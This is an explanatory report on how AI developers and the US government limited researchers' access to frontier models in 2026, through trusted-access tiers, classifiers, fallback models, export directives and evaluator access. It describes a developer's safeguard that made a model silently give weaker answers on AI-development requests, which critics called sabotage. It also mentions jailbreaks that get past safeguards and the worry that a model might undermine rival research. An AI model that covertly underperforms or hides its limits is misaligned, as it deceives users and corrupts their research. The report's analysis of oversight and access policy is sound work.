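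OpenAI has similar conditions for its trusted access for biology. It says applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on behalf of the proposed users. The research purpose must also fit the mission of the applicant's institution. A university virologist should meet these conditions easily, but a retired one working alone would have no affiliation to verify.

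OpenAI also has a narrower scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its services to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. An academic with a suitable project is therefore ineligible if their university has no such agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. CSET noted that the company had also restricted GPT-Rosalind by April.

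### OpenAI's cyber models and Gemini 4 Carbon

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme works much like Anthropic's. After GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so that they could hunt for bugs, study malware and work out how attacks happened. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that unrestricted access was only for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. An academic could qualify as a security researcher. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and then applying to Anthropic's, which is slight but direct evidence that individuals could join. By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on CyScenarioBench in Anthropic's comparison. The two companies' models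 faced different tasks, so the score doesn't show which company's model is better.

Google instead restricted access to the whole of Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its index of model ability. A number theorist loses almost nothing under Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos, but could not use Carbon at all unless Google had selected them, however harmless their work.

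Competition between companies can reduce the effect of this kind of restriction. In Anthropic's November comparison, Carbon scored 64.8% on Terminal-Bench-Science and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%. A scientist without access to Carbon could therefore have used a rival model for similar tasks, but a researcher who wanted to study Carbon itself had no substitute.

### The developer's own staff

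The highest tier is people who work for the developer. They can use a model before its release and without the public safeguards, as well as models that the company never sells.

By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, its protein designers had already used the model to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, by the company's estimate. In one study, nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. In a blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Biologists elsewhere could not yet use the model for such work, so they could not repeat the company's comparisons, although a laboratory working independently on the same problem corroborated one hypothesis about a bacterial protein.

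Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes work with a model identified only as "an internal, general-purpose research model". In just under four weeks, the model rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source programs that predict or design biological molecules, making them about four times faster on average. Anthropic published the new code. Any biologist can run the old and new versions and check that their predictions agree, so verifying that result does not require access to the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can test how much of the work the model did on its own, or try it on problems that Anthropic's staff did not choose.

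Staff also use these models for AI research. Examples of internal use in the Mythos 5 system card include an investigation of a new steering direction, a way to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations. An academic normally enters this tier by taking a job at the company.

### Fields with a trusted route

Anthropic and OpenAI both have trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Researchers in mathematics, history and most of physics don't need one at Anthropic, because Fable's classifiers don't cover those fields. Researchers face difficulty when a classifier covers their field and no programme lifts it.

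In June, Fable 5 sent most chemistry requests to a weaker model, along with biology requests. Anthropic said in August that researchers in both fields were still limited to Opus models, and it has since opened a programme for life scientists. A medicinal chemist probably qualifies, but someone who works on industrial solvents may have nowhere to apply if the classifier flags their work.

AI research has no trusted-access program of its own. Anthropic's classifier for frontier AI development targets work such as designing AI chips and building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of training). Anthropic says the classifier should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But a university group whose project triggers it cannot apply to have it lifted, whereas a security team can apply to have cyber safeguards lifted. The Cyber Verification Program and the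 Life Sciences Verification Program each change safeguards only in their own field.

Safety testing comes closest to an exception. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5 for its system card. Such testers assess what a model can do and whether it is dangerous. An academic who wants to use the model to develop a better training method needs a different kind of access, which at Anthropic only the staff tier clearly provides.

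### High prices and short delays

A high price can keep researchers out without any vetting. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. This pricing is not tiered access as defined above, because the company gives everyone who pays the same model with the same safeguards, without asking who they are.

The distinction matters because a grant or a price cut can solve a problem of cost but cannot remove a classifier. The persuasion experiment would cost $1,800 at Fable 5.2's prices instead of $2,250. Some projects cost much more. In one of its protein-design studies, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, and acknowledged that the vast majority of protein designers could not afford this.

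In August, Anthropic offered discounted plans to laboratories led by academic or non-profit researchers, and up to $50,000 in credits for a single project. The discount depends on who the customer is, but it lowers the price barrier without lifting the restrictions on the model. A biologist who received the full $50,000 could spend it on Opus models but still could not use Fable for professional biology.

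A delay of a few weeks counts as tiered access while it lasts, because the developer has chosen some people to have a stronger model than others. The public release of Fable 5 came nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It ended the restriction for mathematicians but left a lasting one for people who write exploits, because Fable 5 came with the cyber safeguards on.

Fable 5.1 was the newest version of Fable for about nine weeks, so users who always received new versions nine weeks late would spend most of their time one version behind. In November, that meant a gap of 22 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Fable 5.1 had scored 52.6% in September and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% in November. The delay matters most when two groups are working on the same problem and only one has the newer model. It matters much less to someone measuring how a model behaves, provided the model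 is still available when they get access.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause has no fixed end date, so researchers outside the trusted programmes cannot plan studies around the next release.

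## Filters that block requests to do AI research

Unlike tiers, which sort customers, filters sort individual requests. One of Fable 5's filters covers frontier AI development. Anthropic designed it so that users would not notice when it took effect, but abandoned that design within two days.

### The original safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, the company announced a safeguard for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (software that splits one model's training across many chips) and the design of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations). The safeguards for cybersecurity and biology visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, but under this one Fable 5 would still answer, less effectively and with no notice to the user.

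*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of the passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. In the original, Anthropic gave three examples of how it could weaken an answer.

In prompt modification, the company's software can rewrite the user's question or add instructions to it before it reaches the model, for example to keep the answer general. The user does not see these changes.

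A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations while the model computes an answer. Researchers can make one by recording activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts that get detailed answers and prompts that get vague ones, and subtracting one set's average from the other's. Adding the vector pushes the model towards one kind of answer without changing the prompt or the weights.

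Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer could train extra weights that make the model worse at one subject and switch them on only for flagged requests. The effect is much like having a second, weaker model, but costs much less.

Anthropic did not specify which of these methods Fable 5 used. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which it treated as apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress.

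Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop people who are willing to break it. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker.

### The objections and the reversal

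Critics responded within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter requests about cybersecurity and biology openly, even if the filters were frustrating. But he objected that the safeguard for AI development misled the people it affected, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI development requests, as it did for the other subjects.

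Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI. Howard said Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.

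*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Howard also proposed an alternative. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This would be true only until another company used the model to build a better one.

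Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the policy would hinder people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He probably overstated its reach, since the safeguard was aimed at the infrastructure for training large language models. Fable 5's biology classifier, which was visible from the start, was more likely to hinder those researchers.

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". On its developer account, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless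 requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

Zvi Mowshowitz explained the case for hiding the safeguard in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Each visible downgrade shows an adversary where the boundary lies, so the company has to draw it much more widely and catch more innocent requests. He still thought Anthropic had made a serious mistake, because people who never trigger a hidden safeguard may start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd.

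He also noticed a tension with Anthropic's own risk assessment, which lists the possibility that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers as one of the dangers of releasing the model. The original safeguard did something similar, deliberately and in a limited way. Anthropic chose the safeguard, whereas the danger is that a model acts on its own, but a researcher who received a weakened answer could not have told which had happened.

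Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's changelog on 11 June. Some accounts are misleading about the original safeguard. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for instance, describes it as a switch to a less capable model, but the switch to Opus 4.8 was the correction. Anthropic had originally written that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model".

The reversal satisfied some critics more than others. According to thezvi, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the policy's invisible part but said dropping the whole category would be much better. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, wrote that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust more than restricted access would have. He could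 now test Fable in his own work and know when it was restricted. He also wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards, after checking who they were.

### Refusal, fallback and silent degradation

The dispute was partly about what was restricted and partly about how. A company can withhold help by refusing a request, sending it to a weaker model or making the answer worse without telling the user. All three methods may restrict access to the same ability, but they affect the user very differently.

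| Form | What the user receives | What the user knows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The system blocked the request, and sometimes why | Report the gap, appeal or try another company's model |
| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model | Which model answered | Use the answer, discard it or analyse it separately |
| Silent degradation | A worse answer under the name of the chosen model | Nothing about this request | Check every answer independently, or stop using the model |

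Suppose a university group wants to know whether training a language model on textbooks before web pages works better than the reverse. The group asks Fable 5 to write the software for both versions. If the model refuses, the group loses time writing the software itself. If Opus 4.8 takes over halfway, the group can see that different models wrote the two programs and ask Opus to write both. If a hidden safeguard weakens only the second program, starting with textbooks may appear to work better only because the other program was badly written, and the group could publish this false result in good faith.

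The policy of silently degrading answers was itself public. Anyone who read page 13 could learn that Fable 5 would sometimes give weaker answers, but not which answers were affected. This kind of disclosure lets the public debate the policy, but it doesn't help researchers decide which data to throw away.

The boundary between these filters and ordinary training is somewhat blurred. As thezvi points out, every AI company suppresses some outputs, such as sexual or violent ones, in ways users cannot see, and companies do not always understand everything their training has inhibited. Outsiders can study a weakness that training has built into a model by giving it many test questions. But a weakness that appears only when a hidden classifier reacts to a particular request is much harder to study, because the test questions may not trigger it.

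### Flagged requests in the apps and the API

Anthropic's apps and its API handle flagged requests differently. In the apps, a flagged request automatically switches the conversation to Opus. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, and that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

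By default, the API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason with a category, so a program can record which classifier caused the block. Customers can instead choose to have Anthropic's servers pass flagged requests to another model, and the response then records the change. Researchers need to plan for blocked and rerouted requests before they collect data. A blocked request returns HTTP code 200, which normally means success, along with a field that gives the reason for stopping, so a script that checks only for error codes could record a refusal as an empty answer.

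The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A researcher's harmless request to summarize ten uploaded papers could trigger a classifier because of one paragraph in one of them.

In June Anthropic asked users to report mistaken blocks through the feedback command in Claude Code (its programming tool), the thumbs-down button in its apps or, for API requests, a safeguard appeal form. It said these reports would help it tune the classifiers. That may help future users, but Anthropic did not promise to reconsider the blocked request or give a deadline for a reply.

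A false positive can also cost money. Since at least September, Anthropic has charged for a request even if one of its classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier AI development blocks it before the model writes anything. Anthropic says that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If an Opus model then answers the request, the customer also pays for that answer but gets a credit for part of the extra processing cost. Anthropic does not charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifier blocks at the same stage.

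How much a researcher loses through fallback depends on the task. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made the training about 70 times faster on average, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times faster. Opus 4.8 still helped a great deal, but it usually stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough, so part of the difference came from persistence rather than ability.

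### What 0.03% of traffic means

An average over all customers can hide a large effect on a few of them. At a rate of 0.03%, the safeguard flags 300 of every million requests. If the affected organisations send 0.1% of all traffic, or 1,000 of those million requests, and all 300 flagged requests are theirs, the safeguard affects 30% of what they send.

The affected organisations may well be heavier users than average. If they send 1% of all traffic, the same 300 requests are 3% of their traffic. Anthropic's estimate is not detailed enough to show which figure is closer to the truth, but either figure is at least 100 times the average.

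This also helps explain why the hidden version caused so much suspicion. Suppose that 10% of ordinary answers and 50% of deliberately weakened answers are poor. Over all customers, the safeguard would cause about 0.15% of poor answers, so a typical user who blamed it for one would almost certainly be wrong. In an organisation with 30% of its requests flagged, the safeguard would cause about 68% of poor answers. The people most likely to be training language models would therefore have had good reason to suspect the safeguard, but no way to confirm that it was responsible.

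The same estimate doesn't show how often the classifier's flags are correct. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are true targets and the classifier flags 300. If it catches 90 of the targets, the other 210 flags, or 70%, are requests that Anthropic doesn't want to prevent. Those 210 are only about 0.02% of all harmless requests, so a developer could truthfully report a very low false-positive rate even if most of its flags were mistakes.

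A smaller share of flags are mistakes if true targets are more common. If a million requests included 280 true targets and the classifier caught 270 of them, only 30 of its 300 flags would be false. Anthropic's claim that the original safeguard had very few false positives could therefore be correct in either sense, but outsiders can't check how many flags were mistakes without knowing how many true targets there were.

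A classifier that flags more requests usually catches a few more targets but also many more harmless requests. If the classifier in the first example flagged 3,000 requests and caught 98 of the 100 targets, it would block eight more targets and 2,692 more harmless requests. Anthropic described this kind of tradeoff when it warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives.

Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. In his post, thezvi used a tenfold rise, from 0.03% to 0.3% of requests, as a hypothetical. He argued that even a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases would do less damage than widespread fear of a hidden one. He also noted that many people on Twitter were confident that the original rate must have been well above 0.03%, although they could not have counted interventions they were unable to see.

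Individual complaints show that the filters caught some odd requests. A reader of Lambert's newsletter reported that Fable flagged a question about why few researchers had followed up a 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to divide a task into smaller ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, although the question worked normally soon afterwards. The second example is better evidence about the biology classifier than about the one for AI development, and neither example shows how often the filters caught such requests.

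By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development, biology and distillation as the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates. That is mildly reassuring, but the ranking is only relative to Anthropic's other classifiers. The size of any rise in false positives in June is unknown.

### The edges of frontier AI development

Anthropic describes the category as narrow. Its current examples are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a short program that performs one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The category is defined by the type of work rather than the type of customer, so a university doing the same work as a company may trigger the same classifier.

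University pretraining runs are the clearest example of this overlap. A student who trains a very small language model on one chip does not need distributed infrastructure and probably falls outside the category. A group training an open model like OLMo has to split the work across many chips, and the software for this looks much the same whether the model is a commercial product or a public scientific resource. Anthropic does not specify a size in its examples below which a training run stops counting as frontier development. Pretraining pipelines were in the June card but are not in its current list, though both lists are only illustrative.

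Most code for GPUs, the chips that researchers commonly use to train models, should be unaffected. An astronomer who writes a kernel to simulate colliding galaxies is not developing a language model, and Anthropic's current wording does not cover kernels for standard GPUs. Computer scientists who study new kinds of chip are more likely to be affected, because they work on non-standard chips. An Anthropic spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. A professor testing an experimental design has a different purpose but could ask very similar technical questions.

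Interpretability research is not among Anthropic's examples. Recording a model's activations and testing what they represent should normally be allowed, although a team working on a very large model might need distributed software for its experiments. thezvi quoted one user who reported having to phrase interpretability requests carefully, but presumed that people making such complaints were mostly joking or guessing. This is too little evidence to conclude that the classifier blocks interpretability requests in general.

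Anthropic tested whether its models refuse to help with AI safety research by giving them single requests for coding help with a clear safety application. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5, but both refused less often than every earlier Claude model in the comparison.

The result is encouraging for researchers who need help with short pieces of safety code. It is less informative about long projects, in which one flagged file can interrupt hours of work, or about requests whose safety purpose is not obvious. Anthropic does not say whether it repeated the test when it replaced the hidden safeguard. If the published result comes from a test of the hidden version, a count of refusals would have missed any answers that the safeguard weakened without refusing.

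Building a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is usually safe as well, because writing questions and scoring answers does not require any of the restricted work. But a researcher who wants to measure how well Fable can do the restricted work, such as designing a distributed training system, may end up measuring Opus instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers said refusals and fallbacks had prevented them from fully evaluating the model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because a new Anthropic policy requires Fable users to let the company keep their data for 30 days.

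Work that spans two restricted subjects may be even harder. A commenter on Lambert's post who develops language models of genomes had decided not to try Fable at all. That work involves training AI models on biological sequences, so either classifier might flag the requests. Counts of flagged requests don't include cases like this, because people who expect to be blocked may never send a request.

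In June, classifiers blocked thezvi from asking Fable about its own system card, although he had no other trouble with them and Opus 4.8 handled the questions well. He did not say which classifier was responsible. A long document that discusses hacking, dangerous biology and AI development could trigger several of them, which is inconvenient for researchers who study how companies govern their models.

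### Later Claude models and other companies

Anthropic kept the safeguard in later versions of Fable. It highlights safeguards for biology and cybersecurity in the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 system card, published on 1 September. According to Anthropic's help page, the classifier for frontier AI development covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and users of all three can see when a request is switched to another model. Flagged requests in this category now go to Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, the model that answered them in June.

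The restriction has also spread to a cheaper line of models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for a small set of tasks, including kernel development for certain accelerators. Requests they flag go to Opus 5, which has no classifier for this subject. As Anthropic's models improve, more of them may therefore get the filter, while the model that handles flagged requests also gets better. Researchers in restricted areas would then have access to a model that improves over time but stays some distance behind the best public one.

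Anthropic says that it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by considering signals of how trustworthy an account is. If this is extended to AI development, whether a request is blocked will depend on who sends it as well as on its content. That could help a university group with a long record of harmless use, but a new doctoral student would have no such record. AI researchers currently have no verification programme to apply to and can only send feedback.

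OpenAI and Google also have commercial reasons to keep their models from helping competitors. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that terms banning the use of a model to create competing AI systems are industry standard. Such a ban need not change the model's answers, since a company may enforce it by closing an account, whereas a filter can block a single request from a customer who has broken no rule.

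In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's safety filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the reversal. It was assessing all the filters together, including the very broad one for biology, so its judgement does not show how other companies treated requests about AI development. The same questions apply to any company that restricts such requests: whether users can tell that a particular answer was affected, which model produced it, and whether a researcher with a legitimate project can get the restriction lifted.

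## Permission to use restricted models, and who grants it

A researcher who needs a higher tier, or an answer that a filter blocks, has to get permission. Until June 2026 this usually came from the company that built the model. Since then the US government has also been deciding who may use the strongest American models, in one case without notice.

### From application to appeal

Permission has seven parts: eligibility, purpose review, contract terms, monitoring, publication rights, revocation and appeal. Suppose a university group wants to measure how often users can get a model to give dangerous medical advice. Eligibility rules determine who in the group may apply, according to employer, country or track record. In the purpose review, someone judges the project. If the reviewers work for the company and prefer certain topics, the group may change its question to suit them before applying.

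Once a research group has access, the contract limits what it may do with the model and its answers. The company's monitoring software scans the group's requests, and several thousand attempts to extract bad medical advice look much like an attack. Publication rights determine whether the company may read the paper before it is published and cut anything from it. The company may also revoke access halfway through the study, in which case the group needs an appeal decided quickly enough to save the project.

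Generous terms in one area don't make up for harsh terms in another. For example, a group may be free to publish whatever it finds, but without a way to appeal, it can lose its account before it has any findings.

### Competing models and stored data

Most researchers accept the same terms as other customers rather than negotiating their own. The ban on building competing models is the term most likely to trouble AI researchers. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. In 2023 a Stanford group trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The group published the data and code but prohibited commercial use, partly because of OpenAI's terms. Other researchers could study Alpaca, but nobody could freely build on it.

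It is hard to tell what counts as competing. A group that trains a model to summarise court rulings probably isn't competing with the company. A group that trains a general assistant and releases the weights is offering for free what the company sells, even if it only wants a better scientific instrument. The ban on competing matters much less to someone who only tests a model or uses it to sort speeches.

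Rules about stored data, such as Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable users' data for 30 days, affect a different set of researchers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it uses the data to study and stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and admits that the policy creates real difficulties with customers.

Data retention can rule out a study even if the company does not train on the data. If a hospital's patients have consented to their notes being used only where no outside company stores a copy, researchers there cannot send those notes to Fable. They would have to remove the identifying details, find a model with different terms or run an open one. Researchers who investigate Anthropic have another worry, because the company stores their prompts before they publish. Nothing suggests that Anthropic reads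 the prompts to learn about their research, but the researchers have to rely on its word.

### The companies' researcher programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that mainly give outside researchers API credits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* invites projects on responsible deployment, the risks of AI and its effects on society, and encourages early-career researchers to apply. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* offers credits for work on AI safety and alignment "that we consider high priority".

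These credits leave the restrictions in place, as do the discounts Anthropic offered laboratories in August. OpenAI lets researchers spend them only on its publicly available models. In May 2025 Anthropic was telling applicants that it could not provide nonpublic or experimental models through the programme.

The timetable can also be awkward. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and may take up to four weeks after a decision to issue the credits, so a group that misses the September round might start in January. The credits expire after a year and belong to the institution named in the application. OpenAI will not transfer them, so a postdoc who changes university has to apply again.

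The two companies' choices of topics steer research slightly towards questions they want answered. A study of how an AI company sets its prices, for example, would not fit easily into either programme. These choices don't amount to censorship, because anyone refused credits can still pay.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme supports researchers who use models as tools. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*, applicants had to pass a biosecurity review, and the company excluded people from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic may also require the people it selects to sign a publicity and liability release and a statement that they have followed the rules. If they don't return the papers within 14 days, which is a short time for a university's legal office, they may forfeit the credits.

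None of these programmes gives much protection to people whose research looks like misuse. The help page for OpenAI's programme has an entry for researchers who think their work got their account banned. OpenAI says there that it supports responsible safety research but that its usage policies still apply. The entry is weak evidence that such bans happen, and it does not show how often.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot that offered researchers more than credits. It let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR put their own questions to a system that analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations for each group. By contract, Anthropic could review the results only for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Accuracy is the most open-ended of these grounds, because reviewing for it can mean disputing the finding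 itself.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) shows that the company picked the three partner research groups itself. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the researchers never saw a raw conversation and had about 60 days to analyse the results. Anthropic published the aggregate data (2,077 rows), so other scientists can check the arithmetic in the three groups' papers, but they cannot sort the conversations into different categories to see whether the findings hold.

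### The June 2026 export directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, so American scientists lost access too. Older Claude models kept working.

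*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, quotes the letter as citing technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 by asking it to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

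Unlike a company vetting users, the officials behind the order did not consider what anyone was using the model for. The order applied equally to a German historian translating letters with Fable and to a foreign intelligence service, and neither had anywhere to apply for an exception.

The government relaxed the order on 26 June, but only to let what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" use Mythos 5. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) noted that Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, was still unavailable. For a time, researchers outside the approved group could use neither model, even though its members could use the less restricted one. Fable 5 was back in general use by August.

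### Deemed exports and mixed research groups

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a company needs a licence to send a chip design to Iran, a professor in Ohio needs one to show the design to an Iranian student. People with US permanent residence (a green card) or asylum do not count as foreign persons.

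Universities can usually avoid the problem through the fundamental research exclusion. The regulations do not apply to technology that comes from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A laboratory can therefore discuss its own unpublished results with students from any country.

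The exclusion has two limits that matter for AI. First, it covers the results of research but not controlled technology that someone else supplies for it. If a company lent a university the weights of a controlled model, the university's findings could be exempt, but the weights would not be. Second, a sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's own confidential information, but the research can lose the exclusion if the contract lets the sponsor suppress the results. A group that gives up publication rights in exchange for deeper access may no longer be able to share its work with its own foreign members.

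Ordinary deemed-export rules would rarely cover a conversation with a hosted model, because the user receives answers rather than the model's code or weights. The Commerce Department had taken a similar view of other software that customers use over the internet. The June directive instead covered access itself. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

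A nationality test would fit badly with the way universities work. According to the US National Science Foundation, people on temporary visas earn more than half of the country's doctorates in computer science. In a laboratory with an American professor, a German postdoc, doctoral students from India and China, and a technician with a green card, only the professor would clearly have been allowed to use Fable 5 under the wording that Anthropic published. The usual definition of a foreign person excludes green card holders, but the directive referred to "any foreign national", and the published sentence made no exception for permanent residents or for fundamental research.

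The professor could run every experiment alone, but it is unclear whether a student who reads the transcripts also has "access". The group could split the project so that the foreign members never touch the model, but then they could not check results published under their names. Or everyone could use a weaker model. Many groups would probably choose that, since it needs no lawyer and treats all members alike, but the restriction would then limit the American professor as much as the students. The first two arrangements make it hard to keep Merton's norm of universalism, which holds that a scientist's nationality should not affect their standing.

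No university had to make this choice in June, because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. A university would face it if the government issued a similar order after Anthropic had built a way to sort its customers by nationality.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and approval by government

On the day the government relaxed the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI had not named any of them, so outsiders could not tell whether they included a university. At least one research organisation, METR, had worked with the model. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Sol, done in partnership with OpenAI and published the same day.

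OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It described the limited release as a short step toward wider availability within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were choosing companies one by one without any law, process or oversight.

The process rested on an executive order that Trump had signed at the start of June. The order set up a framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described companies' participation as voluntary. According to RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Developers can ask officials whether a model meets the threshold, but scientists have no way to find out when the next model will be available.

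In July the administration's role appeared to grow. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The report relied on two unnamed sources, who disputed the White House's statement that participation was still voluntary. If they were right, a university laboratory seeking the strongest security models that summer needed approval from officials who had published no criteria, after first getting a company's approval under its published criteria.

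### The UK institute's lost month

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had routinely tested frontier models before release. In September 2026 it reportedly lost that access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which went on sale on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

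On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. He also describes the September instruction as an order rather than a request, and says it led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. Both accounts depend on other newspapers' reports, and Kelly got no reply from either company, so the details are uncertain.

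The institute could still have tested the released models as an ordinary customer, but it lost the chance to find problems before release and access to any version with fewer safeguards than the public one. It regained its access because a minister could lobby the White House. A laboratory at a British university would have no similar way to appeal.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR received far deeper access than any credit programme offers. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require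 redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within those categories.

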